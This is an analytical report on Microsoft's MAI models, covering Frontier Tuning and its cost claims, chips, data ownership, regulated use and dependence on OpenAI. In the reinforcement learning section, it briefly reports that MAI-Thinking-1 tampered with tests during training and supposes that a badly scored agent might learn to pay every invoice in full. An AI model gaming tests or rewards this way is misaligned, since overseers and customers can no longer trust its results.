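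Microsoft AI's website describes MAI Realtime 1 as a model for speech-to-speech conversations, and gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) includes it among the November releases. Most of the available detail concerns an August test version available to a few partners. It could listen and speak at the same time, so a user could interrupt and the model would adjust its answer, according to 钟 (2026), in *微软测试首款自研全双工AI语音模型MAI Realtime*. It had two voices and could change language during a conversation. 钟 reports 16 supported languages, while Enterprise DNA (2026) reports 18 and adds that the model could search the web and use other tools while talking.

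## What is Frontier Tuning, and does it cut costs tenfold?

Frontier Tuning is Microsoft's service for training an AI model further on a company's own work, inside a simulated copy of the company's workplace. At Build, Suleyman told developers that MAI models tuned this way had matched or beaten OpenAI's at about a tenth of the cost. That cost figure was a projection from prices. Customers have since reported costs ten to fifty times lower, but they compared a small tuned model with a much larger general one, so most of the saving probably comes from the difference in size.

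### From old invoices to a trained model

Suppose a wholesaler wants an AI agent to settle supplier invoices that don't match the order. The company and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026), which announced the service.

1. **Records.** The wholesaler collects 2,000 past disputes, with the invoices, delivery notes, emails and clerks' decisions. It adds its written rules, such as a manager's approval for any payment above $5,000.
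2. **Environment.** Microsoft's engineers build a reinforcement learning environment (RLE) with stand-ins for the accounting and email software, so the model can "pay" an invoice without moving real money.
3. **Scoring.** The right payment earns 1 point, a needless referral to a manager earns 0.3, and a wrong or unapproved payment earns nothing.
4. **Practice.** The model tries 1,600 of the disputes several times each. In one, a supplier has billed for 110 boxes and delivered 100. One attempt pays for 110, another asks a manager, and a third checks the delivery note and pays for 100. Training adjusts the model towards the third.
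5. **Test.** The engineers try the model on the other 400 disputes, which it hasn't practised on.
6. **Use.** The wholesaler's staff start using the agent, and their new disputes become material for more practice.

In June, customers could get the service only by working with Microsoft's "forward deployed engineers", who define the task, set the scoring, run the training and deliver the agent. Microsoft planned to add the service to Foundry and to Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. It was also expanding such hands-on work through a $2.5 billion programme to place AI engineers with customers, according to *Microsoft is spending $2.5bn on deploying AI engineers to its customers* (Hale, 2026).

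Besides the trained model, the finished agent includes instructions, search tools and the software that runs them. It can try several models, from both Microsoft AI and OpenAI, before answering a question. A customer who chose MAI for its data lineage would therefore need to ask which models the agent may call.

### How this differs from prompting and ordinary fine-tuning

| Method | What the customer supplies | What changes | Main weakness |
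|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions and a few examples with every request | Nothing in the model | Space is limited, and the customer pays for the same text each time |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Examples paired with good answers | The model's parameters | The model copies answers without seeing the results of its own actions |
| Frontier Tuning | Tasks, tools and scoring | The parameters, and the software around the model | The model learns whatever the scoring rewards, including mistakes in it |

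Microsoft advertises shorter prompts as one way that fine-tuning saves money, but the saving can be small. The wholesaler would save $600 by removing 3,000 tokens of instructions from each of a million requests, at the $0.20 per million input tokens that GitHub charged for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Prompts are also easier to correct than tuned models. If the approval limit changes from $5,000 to $4,000, someone can edit a prompt in a minute, while a tuned model may need more training to stop applying the old limit.

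Reinforcement learning is most useful when the work takes many steps and checking the result is easier than writing an ideal answer. It needs careful scoring. If the wholesaler rewarded the model for closing disputes quickly, the model might learn to pay every invoice in full, much as MAI-Thinking-1 tampered with tests during its software training.

Many companies will also have few tasks to train a model on. Microsoft trained its first coding model in more than 150,000 environments, whereas the wholesaler has 1,600 disputes. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning Research and Applied Science*, which describes the team behind the service, lists learning from few examples among the "fundamental challenges" the team is still working on, along with identifying which step of a long task deserves credit for the result.

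Microsoft had sold a version of this before. According to Microsoft, the legal technology start-up DraftWise used reinforcement fine-tuning on Azure to adapt OpenAI models to contract work. Frontier Tuning adds a managed environment, MAI models and the promise of continuous learning. Josh Bersin's *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning* (2026), an enthusiastic account from an early customer, describes an optional agent that collects feedback on how useful each action was, so that the model keeps training itself.

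### The tenfold claims

In the keynote, Suleyman said a model tuned for Excel was "comparable to GPT 5.4" on public and private benchmarks while being up to ten times more efficient. He said another, tuned for the consulting firm McKinsey, had the highest win rate and beat GPT-5.5 on quality at a tenth of the cost.

A footnote to Microsoft AI's transcript explains the figure for both OpenAI models. Microsoft "projects" ten times as many output tokens per dollar, using OpenAI's public prices and MAI prices "scaled across model sizes using serving-cost differentials". This means Microsoft estimated the price for one model size from the price of an MAI model of another size, so it may have used a price that no customer was paying.

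As with the coding models, the cost of a finished task also depends on success rates and the length of answers. The saving from switching models is:

saving = (P_G / P_M) × (T_G / T_M) × (s_M / s_G)

P is the price per token, T is the number of tokens per attempt and s is the share of attempts that succeed. G stands for the GPT model and M for the MAI model. Microsoft projected only the first ratio. Suppose it is 10, but the MAI model uses 50% more tokens and succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the GPT model. The saving is then 10 × (1/1.5) × (0.8/0.9), or about 5.9-fold. If the MAI model also generates four candidate answers before choosing one, and the GPT model generates only one, the saving falls to about 1.5-fold.

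The projection leaves out the cost of the tuning itself. If a large model costs 10 cents per dispute and a tuned one costs 1 cent, a wholesaler with 20,000 disputes a year saves $1,800. The wholesaler would need 167 years to recover $300,000 of engineering work, while a company with 20 million similar tasks a year would need two months. The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* put the promised cost of MAI models at a quarter to half that of other frontier models, a much smaller saving than the keynote's.

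Microsoft gave just as little evidence on quality. It didn't name the Excel benchmarks, publish scores or say how many tasks they included. For the McKinsey test, it didn't report the kind of work, the number of comparisons, the margin of victory or who the judges were. With 100 comparisons, a 55% win rate could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear whether GPT-5.5 received McKinsey's rules and examples in its prompt. If it didn't, the test mainly showed that a model does better when it has the customer's rules and examples.

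The 8 June version of Suleyman's launch post attributes the second result to "a market-leading organization" without naming McKinsey. Microsoft's announcement of the service lists McKinsey as an early customer but gives no result for it. McKinsey doesn't appear to have published one either.

### What happened to the Excel model

Microsoft published more about Excel seven weeks later. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) describes how the company continued training MAI-Code-1-Flash in an Excel environment. The model performed actions in a spreadsheet, a grader scored the output, and Microsoft updated the model's parameters.

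By then the model was live, and Microsoft judged it "on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks" based on user feedback. User feedback is closer to real work than a benchmark, but the most common spreadsheet tasks may be easy enough that most good models would tie on them. The post describes the model only as more cost-efficient and gives no tenfold figure.

The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* objects that GPT-5.6 comes in several versions and reasoning modes, and that Microsoft didn't specify which it used. The article also points to independent benchmarks that put MAI models well behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Those benchmarks don't measure spreadsheet work, so they don't refute the Excel claim, but they make the missing details more important.

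The cost saving is plausible because the Excel model can run on Nvidia's older H100 and A100 chips, which Microsoft says "significantly lowers the cost of deployment for Microsoft". Customers who pay a fixed price for Excel's AI features don't automatically get any of that saving, and The Decoder argues that Microsoft keeps it as profit.

Microsoft planned to use the same approach for Copilot Chat, Outlook and PowerPoint. By November it had adapted MAI Code 2 Flash into a single model, MAI Work Flash, that serves Microsoft 365 products, according to TrustList.

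### Later customer results

By December, Microsoft was advertising more specific claims. The results below come from *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own*, Microsoft AI's product page for the service.

| Customer | Task | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Analysing a 5G network | Beat GPT-6.1 Sol on held-out tests | 50 times cheaper than Sol |
| Optimizely | Writing code for A/B tests | Score rose from 66.1 to 83.6, above Sol's | About 1/15 of Sol's per successful result |
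| Woven by Toyota | Making car software follow a safety coding standard | Fixed 44% of the cases where other models' fixes needed rework | Less than 1/10 of the other models' |
| Alaska Airlines | Classifying aircraft reports | 91% accurate, above Sol | "A fraction" of Sol's |

These customer accounts are better evidence than the June claims because named companies describe particular tasks. AT&T also tested the model on material left out of its training. But Microsoft chose which customers to feature, and the page doesn't give the number of test cases for any of them.

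Frontier Tuning's savings are less surprising given that some untuned models also cost far less than GPT-6.1 Sol. In Microsoft's own coding tests, described earlier, MAI Code 2 Flash cost about 15 times less per task than Sol at the promotional price, and about 7 times less at full price. OpenAI's small model, GPT-6 Luna, cost 9.5 times less than Sol. A company that could accept weaker results could therefore get close to a tenfold saving by switching to a smaller OpenAI model without tuning it.

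Tuning can make those results good enough, and Optimizely's figures allow a rough estimate of how much it contributes to the saving. If the scores are pass rates and each attempt costs the same before and after tuning, tuning cut the cost per success by 21% (1 − 66.1/83.6). The rest of the fifteenfold saving came from using a cheaper model. AT&T's figure is too large to explain this way. The tuned model may give much shorter answers on AT&T's task, but the page has no token counts to confirm this.

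Woven got its 44% by testing the tuned model on cases that the other models had got wrong. Those models might have fixed some of them on a second attempt, so tuning may not account for the whole figure. The 44% also doesn't show how often the tuned model fails on cases the others got right, and it would have to do well on both groups to replace them.

Microsoft's human resources department reported the largest improvement, with its agent going from completing 13% of tasks successfully to 87%. Microsoft doesn't say how many tasks were tested, who or what judged success, or what the original agent was like. If that agent couldn't read the company's HR policies, giving it access to them might alone have produced much of the gain.

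### Maia 200

Suleyman claimed in the keynote that MAI models got "a further 1.4x performance-per-watt gain" on Maia 200, Microsoft's own chip for running AI models. This came on top of a 30% improvement Nadella had just mentioned.

With 1.4 times the performance per watt, the same work needs about 71% of the electricity. If electricity were a tenth of the cost of running a model, the total cost would fall by only about 3%. The gain matters more where a data centre can't get more power, because the same supply could produce 40% more tokens.

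The baseline for the 1.4 times figure is unclear. Suleyman mentioned comparing Maia 200 with Nvidia's GB200 just before giving it, which suggests that the GB200 is the baseline. But the launch post attributes the gain to designing the models and chip together, so Microsoft may have compared MAI models on Maia before and after that work. The transcript also leaves unclear what the 30% measures. If it is performance per watt too and has the same baseline, the combined gain is 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82. If it is performance per dollar, the two can't meaningfully be multiplied.

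Microsoft has already announced a successor, Maia 300. It is expected to generate 40% more tokens per megawatt and enter production use in 2027, according to GadgetBond's *Microsoft unveils Maia 300 as it shifts AI inference to custom chips* (2026).

### Who holds the data and the weights?

Suleyman told the Build audience that "only you control the resulting model". Customers do control who uses it, but Microsoft still supplies the original weights and the computers.

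Microsoft introduced MAI Licensed Weights in November. Companies can customise an MAI model and run it in their own Azure account, but Microsoft doesn't publish the weights, according to *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (Maldonado, 2026). The licence allows customers to run the model only in Azure, according to *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026). A customer who leaves Azure would therefore lose access to the model.

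The outside hosts Fireworks and Baseten were also meant to let developers tune a model's weights without Microsoft's engineers or its managed environment. A keynote footnote lists MAI-Thinking-1 for Baseten but no model for Fireworks. Microsoft didn't promise in the keynote or the launch post that developers could download the weights, so the host may keep them.

The tasks and scoring may be worth more to a customer than the tuned model. At Build, Nadella urged companies to have "your own private evals", according to Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place*. With a private test, the wholesaler could compare any new model on its own invoices and train a replacement when the old one is withdrawn. That withdrawal could come soon, as GitHub scheduled the withdrawal of MAI-Code-1-Flash from Copilot 100 days after its launch. But if the wholesaler's environment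 works only with Microsoft's software, the wholesaler would have to rebuild part of that environment to train another company's model.

### What a regulated company would need to check

Banks, hospitals and law firms often have to keep data in a particular country and show who had access to it. Microsoft promises that everything Frontier Tuning produces will stay inside the customer's "compliance boundary". The announcement doesn't define this as a place, and Microsoft's other tuning services have different rules:

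- **Copilot Tuning**, an older service for adapting Microsoft 365 agents, trains and runs models in the customer's own region. A European customer's tuning stays in EU data centres, according to Microsoft.
- **Ordinary fine-tuning on Azure** has a global option that may copy both the training data and the new weights to another region. When Microsoft introduced it, customers who needed to keep data in one place could use a regional option in the United States or Sweden.

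A Frontier Tuning customer should therefore get the location written into its contract.

Access is also harder to control once data has become part of a model. Under Frontier Tuning, only people with access to a model's training data may use the model. If a bank trained one model on files from its lending and investment teams, only staff cleared to see both sets of files could use it. The bank might therefore need two models, each trained on less data.

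A model retains what it has learned from a file even after the file is deleted. For Copilot Tuning, Microsoft advises customers to "treat each model as a copy of the trained data". If a client asks a law firm to erase a document used in training, the firm may have to retrain or delete the model.

According to Microsoft, Copilot Tuning administrators can see all tuned agents in one list and block or delete them, and deleting an agent also removes its model and the stored copy of its data. itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that administrators can also limit tuning to chosen users or switch it off. These controls help an auditor find a model but not determine why it approved a particular loan.

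Continuous learning makes auditing harder still. Longform.social describes Frontier Tuning as continuously collecting signals from people's work, whereas ordinary fine-tuning happens at intervals. A bank that tested its model in March may be using a different one in June. The bank would need a way to freeze an approved version and test each update before staff use it.

Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention any certification for Frontier Tuning. A security certificate for Azure would cover how Microsoft runs its data centres, but the customer would still have to show that its tuned model gives sound advice. This matters in practice for the accounting firm EY, which plans to give a tuned tax agent to 75,000 staff.

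### The Mayo Clinic model

Microsoft's medical project with the Mayo Clinic gives the customer the most ownership. Mayo will own the finished model, while buyers of MAI Licensed Weights get only a licence. The model is meant to help doctors diagnose disease earlier and choose treatments. The project's de-identified patient data includes records that follow people over time.

Mayo Clinic's announcement describes ownership as a way to protect patients' trust and keep responsibility for the data. Mayo can test and improve the model in its hospitals before Microsoft offers it to others.

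A hospital would want to know more than who owns the model. The announcement doesn't specify whether Mayo could run the model outside Azure, who decides when it is ready for other hospitals, or how the partners will share the income. It also doesn't specify whether the project starts from an existing MAI model. If it does, Mayo might own the finished model but depend on Microsoft's rights in the original. Removing names from records reduces the risk to patients, but a long medical history can be distinctive enough to identify someone.

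As of early December, the partners do not appear to have released the model, test results or a launch date. *Our values in operation*, Microsoft AI's page on health, still describes the model as under development. The page also cites an earlier Microsoft system, MAI-DxO, which in research tests diagnosed difficult cases more accurately than a group of physicians. That result doesn't show how the Mayo model will perform with real patients, whose records are often incomplete and whose doctors must decide which tests to order.

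## Has Microsoft come to depend less on OpenAI?

Microsoft depends less on OpenAI for images, speech, and routine coding and spreadsheet work than it did in June 2026. In July it still relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for most Copilot traffic, and OpenAI remains one of its largest customers and investments. Microsoft's newest pre-trained model comes close to a recent one from OpenAI, but Microsoft does not appear to have turned it into a general reasoning model yet.

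Outsiders can roughly measure four parts of Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI: the share of requests in Microsoft's products that OpenAI's models answer, what Microsoft pays for those models, what it earns from OpenAI, and whether it could replace OpenAI's best models. These can change independently. For example, Microsoft could answer every request with its own models and still lose billions of dollars if OpenAI failed.

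### Which models answer requests?

On 7 July, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had started using MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft did this where its models cost less or made it easier to keep data in a required location. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still handled most Copilot traffic. Microsoft does not appear to have published the exact shares of traffic.

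Three weeks later, Suleyman (2026), in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, listed products that were using MAI models:

| Product | MAI model | What Microsoft reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Image Creator | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Now the default |
| PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Chip costs up to 84% lower than with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 |
| OneDrive | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Default for the main editing features, with a 26% higher rate of saved edits |
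| Dynamics 365 Contact Center | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | Chip costs up to 89% lower |
| Dragon Copilot, for medical staff | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Half as many transcription and language-identification errors |
| Excel | A version of MAI-Code-1-Flash | Comparable to GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks |
| GitHub Copilot | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Code accepted about 10% more often than that of GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 |

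Five of the seven models involve images or speech. A general assistant also needs a language model to interpret requests and determine how to answer them. Microsoft AI's *Bringing Ode Poetry to life with MAI's audio models*, for example, describes an app that listens to people and recommends poems. It names the MAI models that transcribe and generate speech, but not the language model that handles the conversation.

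The savings in the table are maximums and apply only to the work Microsoft has moved to its MAI models. If those models took over 30% of a product's computing and did it for 84% less, the product's total computing cost would fall by about 25%.

The best evidence on language models comes from GitHub Copilot, because developers there can also use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft AI reports that developers were 6% more likely to come back on several days with MAI-Code-1-Flash than with GPT-5.4 Mini, and 11% more likely than with Haiku 4.5, both of which are small models. Developers may have given the models different tasks, so the figures don't show that Microsoft's model would do better on the same work. In the July earnings call, Microsoft emphasised that these developers still had access to "frontier capabilities from OpenAI and Anthropic".

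Microsoft has moved more slowly with its main office assistant. IntuitionLabs quotes Microsoft as saying that Microsoft 365 Copilot "will continue to be powered by OpenAI's latest models", while the consumer features Copilot Daily and Copilot Podcasts use MAI models. Companies building agents in Copilot Studio can choose between Microsoft's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Microsoft had adapted an MAI model for its office products by November (see the section on Frontier Tuning), but it is unclear how many requests that model handles.

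### How Microsoft divides security work with OpenAI

Microsoft has disclosed more about this division of work in security. Its MDASH system uses more than 100 AI agents to find software vulnerabilities, check them and help fix them. In late July, Microsoft AI added MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model from the same line as MAI-Thinking-1, designed to handle up to 90% of MDASH's tasks. It kept GPT-5.4 for the hardest 10%. Microsoft reported that this combination cost half as much as its previous best, which used three OpenAI models.

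OpenAI's tenth of the tasks could still account for most of the cost. If a task cost ten times as much with GPT-5.4 as with Microsoft's model, then in every 100 tasks, the 90 done by Microsoft's model would cost 90 units and the 10 done by GPT-5.4 would cost 100, or 53% of the total.

The combined system scored 96% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real code. *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier* (Kobsik, 2026) reports that this was 12 percentage points above Anthropic's Mythos, but that MDASH still sends hard tasks to OpenAI's models. The score therefore doesn't show what Microsoft's model can do alone.

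The size of the lead is also uncertain. Microsoft clarified in August that the 96% counts any input that crashes the program, even if it triggers a different flaw from the one in the test. MDASH scored 90.4% when at least one of its attempts had to trigger the known flaw, and 86.3% when it had to choose a single attempt. If Mythos was 12 points below 96%, it scored about 84%, roughly two points below MDASH's strictest result. Which MDASH score is the fair comparison depends on the rule Anthropic's score followed.

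Customers seem to like the combination. Those who tried it once chose it for nearly nine in ten of their later scans, and it came to account for almost half of all MDASH scans. These are the clearest figures Microsoft has given for the use of an MAI model in one of its products, although the scans can still include work by GPT-5.4. The next version, MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash, does more of the work itself and made scans 18% cheaper in Microsoft's tests.

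Microsoft launched a third version, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, on 17 November at its Ignite conference. Microsoft AI claims that it beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a related test, CyberGymE2E, at less than 2% of the cost per task. The quality claim matters more than the cost claim, because a small specialist model should be much cheaper than a large general one. If customers see the same result on their own code, Microsoft will have less reason to send hard security tasks to OpenAI.

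The security model was one of seven that Microsoft launched at Ignite. The others included MAI Code 2 and its Flash version, MAI Image 2.7 and the speech-to-speech model MAI Realtime 1. Microsoft did not launch a successor to MAI-Thinking-1, and it would need a much stronger general reasoning model to replace OpenAI's in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### MAI-Base-2

The next reasoning model will probably start from MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft AI (2026) announced on 15 October. Like MAI-Base-1, it needs further training before it can work as an assistant, but it is much larger:

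| | MAI-Base-1 | MAI-Base-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 962 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 34.7 billion | 80 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 30 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Nvidia GB200 chips | 8,192 | 16,000 |
| Length of the run | About 21 days | 38 days |
| Estimated operations | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

The last row uses the same rule as before, six operations per active parameter per token. By this estimate, MAI-Base-2 took nearly four times as much computing as MAI-Base-1. Its total is only about a quarter of 10²⁶ operations, a level Grok 3 passed in early 2025.

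Microsoft attributes much of the improvement to better methods. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, Microsoft calculated that MAI-Base-2 uses training compute 6.3 to 12.7 times as efficiently as MAI-Base-1, depending on the test. Even at the low end, Microsoft would have needed about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to match that result with its old methods. It also calculated that MAI-Base-2 needed 4.2 to 12.3 times fewer operations than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base to reach similar results. On Microsoft's private test sets, MAI-Base-2 beat every open-weight model in the comparison, including Kimi, Qwen and MiMo models.

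One of the changes was to put experts in every layer, where Microsoft had previously put them in only every other layer. This became practical after Microsoft raised the share of the chips' capacity that the expert layers use from 24% to 35%. Microsoft also adopted Muon, a method of adjusting the parameters that makes better use of training than the more common AdamW.

On the day of the announcement, Suleyman told staff that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026) relays the remarks from Business Insider. If Suleyman meant total operations, OpenAI would have used about 10²⁶, which is plausible for a leading laboratory. A fourfold reduction is also plausible, given how much Microsoft improved its own methods in one generation.

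Microsoft used technical information it held about OpenAI's models to compare them privately with its own. It therefore relied on the partnership to judge how close it was to no longer needing OpenAI. Most other laboratories couldn't have made the same comparison.

### What does a score of 0.819 mean?

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and help set shared safety standards. Log-perplexity, the version OpenAI published, is the measure Microsoft used to design MAI-Base-1. According to Cornelißen's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measured it on some of its internal source code.

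Suleyman replied the same day. Microsoft had tested its models on that code with OpenAI's permission. MAI-Base-1 scored 0.878 and MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819. In *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, Faisal (2026) quotes Suleyman as saying that MAI-Base-2's score was "in the same ballpark" as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

The formula is:

L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model receives the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token, takes the negative logarithm of each probability and averages the results. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative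 logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, would be 0.77.

Reversing the logarithm turns each score into a typical probability for the right token. The OpenAI scores below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
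| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |

Microsoft's score improved by 0.059 between its two base models, and the OpenAI model that scored 0.76 is another 0.059 ahead. Closing that gap would probably take more effort than the last improvement did, because prediction errors shrink more slowly as a model gets better. OpenAI is also still improving, and it expects "further transformative capabilities" at lower scores, between 0.68 and 0.70.

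In October, Suleyman told staff that MAI-Base-2 beat the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, but in November he claimed publicly only that the two were close. He would probably have announced a win on OpenAI's test if there had been one. His two claims can both be true, since Microsoft's model may do better on some kinds of text and slightly worse on OpenAI's code.

### Why the tokenizer matters

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how a model divides the text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 20. If one divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their log-perplexities are 20/25, or 0.80, and 20/20, or 1.00. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* therefore warns against comparing models with different vocabularies.

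MAI-Base-1 uses OpenAI's tokenizer, and Suleyman said that MAI-Base-2 does too, so the two companies' recent scores are directly comparable. For future comparisons, Suleyman suggested bits per byte, which laboratories with other tokenizers could also use. This measure divides the total penalty by the length of the original text. In the example, both models would score 0.29.

Comparisons with OpenAI's oldest models are less reliable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an earlier tokenizer, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small.

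A more serious limitation is that the score covers only pre-training. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The finished models improved enormously over that time, mostly because OpenAI taught them to reason. Writing out a chain of thought doesn't improve a model's log-perplexity. MAI-Base-2 could therefore match the base of GPT-5.6 Sol and still become a weaker assistant if Microsoft's later training is less effective.

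The test is also made of code, so it is a poor measure of how well a model writes a letter or answers a medical question. It could favour OpenAI if OpenAI used this code to guide its design choices, but it could also favour Microsoft, which devoted more than half of MAI-Base-1's training to code.

The published scores are also not enough to confirm that Microsoft used a quarter of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI plotted its scores by date, and Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted by number of training operations, which would allow a proper test of Suleyman's claim.

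### What Microsoft pays and earns

Microsoft and OpenAI do not appear to have announced any change to their contract since the April amendment, which ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments on the OpenAI products it resells. The end of those payments helps explain why Microsoft describes the benefits of replacing OpenAI's models as lower chip costs.

Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI is much larger than any saving it has disclosed. Its stake may be worth more than $100 billion, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI has also committed to spend $250 billion on Azure and pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a cap.

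PowerPoint's use of an MAI model to make pictures changes none of this. Microsoft might even lose some income if its models became very popular, because OpenAI would have less revenue to share with it as customers switched. Microsoft would presumably earn more from its own models, but it has good reason to want OpenAI to do well. 凤凰网 notes that even criticism of OpenAI's models could reduce the value of Microsoft's investment.

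### Could Microsoft replace OpenAI's models?

In the July earnings call, Microsoft described a system in which "every model is substitutable". The system stores an agent's instructions, memory and tools separately from the model, so Microsoft can replace the model without rebuilding the product. The new model can then use the same customer records and software.

Suleyman gave resilience as a reason in his post that month. A security incident, a disagreement with the supplier or a geopolitical dispute could cut a company off from a model it relies on. Microsoft had already faced this possibility in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

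But in the same post, Suleyman advises optimising models, software and training environments together, which makes it harder to substitute one model for another. Microsoft trained MAI-Code-1-Flash, for example, in the software that runs GitHub Copilot. The more closely a product and its model fit each other, the more quality the product is likely to lose when the model is replaced. Even if Microsoft keeps the parts separate, it may still need weeks of adjustment and testing after a swap.

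A replacement also has to be good enough. If Microsoft lost access to OpenAI's best models tomorrow, it could probably keep most of its image, speech and routine coding features running with MAI models. For the hardest reasoning and long software tasks, it would be more likely to turn to Claude, which would replace some of its dependence on OpenAI with dependence on Anthropic.

### Independence or insurance?

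The State of AI, an industry publication, says Microsoft is moving towards independence and calls the direction "unambiguous". It reports that Microsoft sends requests in its own products to MAI models whenever those models match or beat the leading alternative. Stan also says Microsoft is steadily but gradually reducing its reliance on its partners. Suleyman's statements about being "set free" and self-sufficient support this reading.

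Microsoft AI's leaders present the models as insurance rather than a replacement for OpenAI's, according to IntuitionLabs. On this view, Microsoft wants to be able to leave OpenAI but doesn't necessarily intend to. Being able to leave would protect it against losing access and strengthen its position in negotiations. Microsoft's emphasis on resilience and Nadella's decision to keep offering OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both fit this view.

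Training its own models is cheap insurance for Microsoft against relying on OpenAI. The MAI-Base-2 run used about 14.6 million chip-hours (16,000 chips × 38 days × 24 hours). At an assumed $4 an hour, that would cost about $58 million, less than 0.1% of a $100 billion stake in OpenAI. Staff, experiments and later training would add a lot to the bill, but the investment could still make sense even if Microsoft never replaced OpenAI's models in its main products.

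So far, Microsoft seems to depend less on OpenAI for images and speech, where it has made its own models the default in several products. Its work on general reasoning looks more like insurance. Its intentions would be clearer if it built a reasoning model on MAI-Base-2, especially one good enough to run Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft has time to decide whether to use such a model instead of OpenAI's, because its licence to OpenAI's models lasts until 2032.
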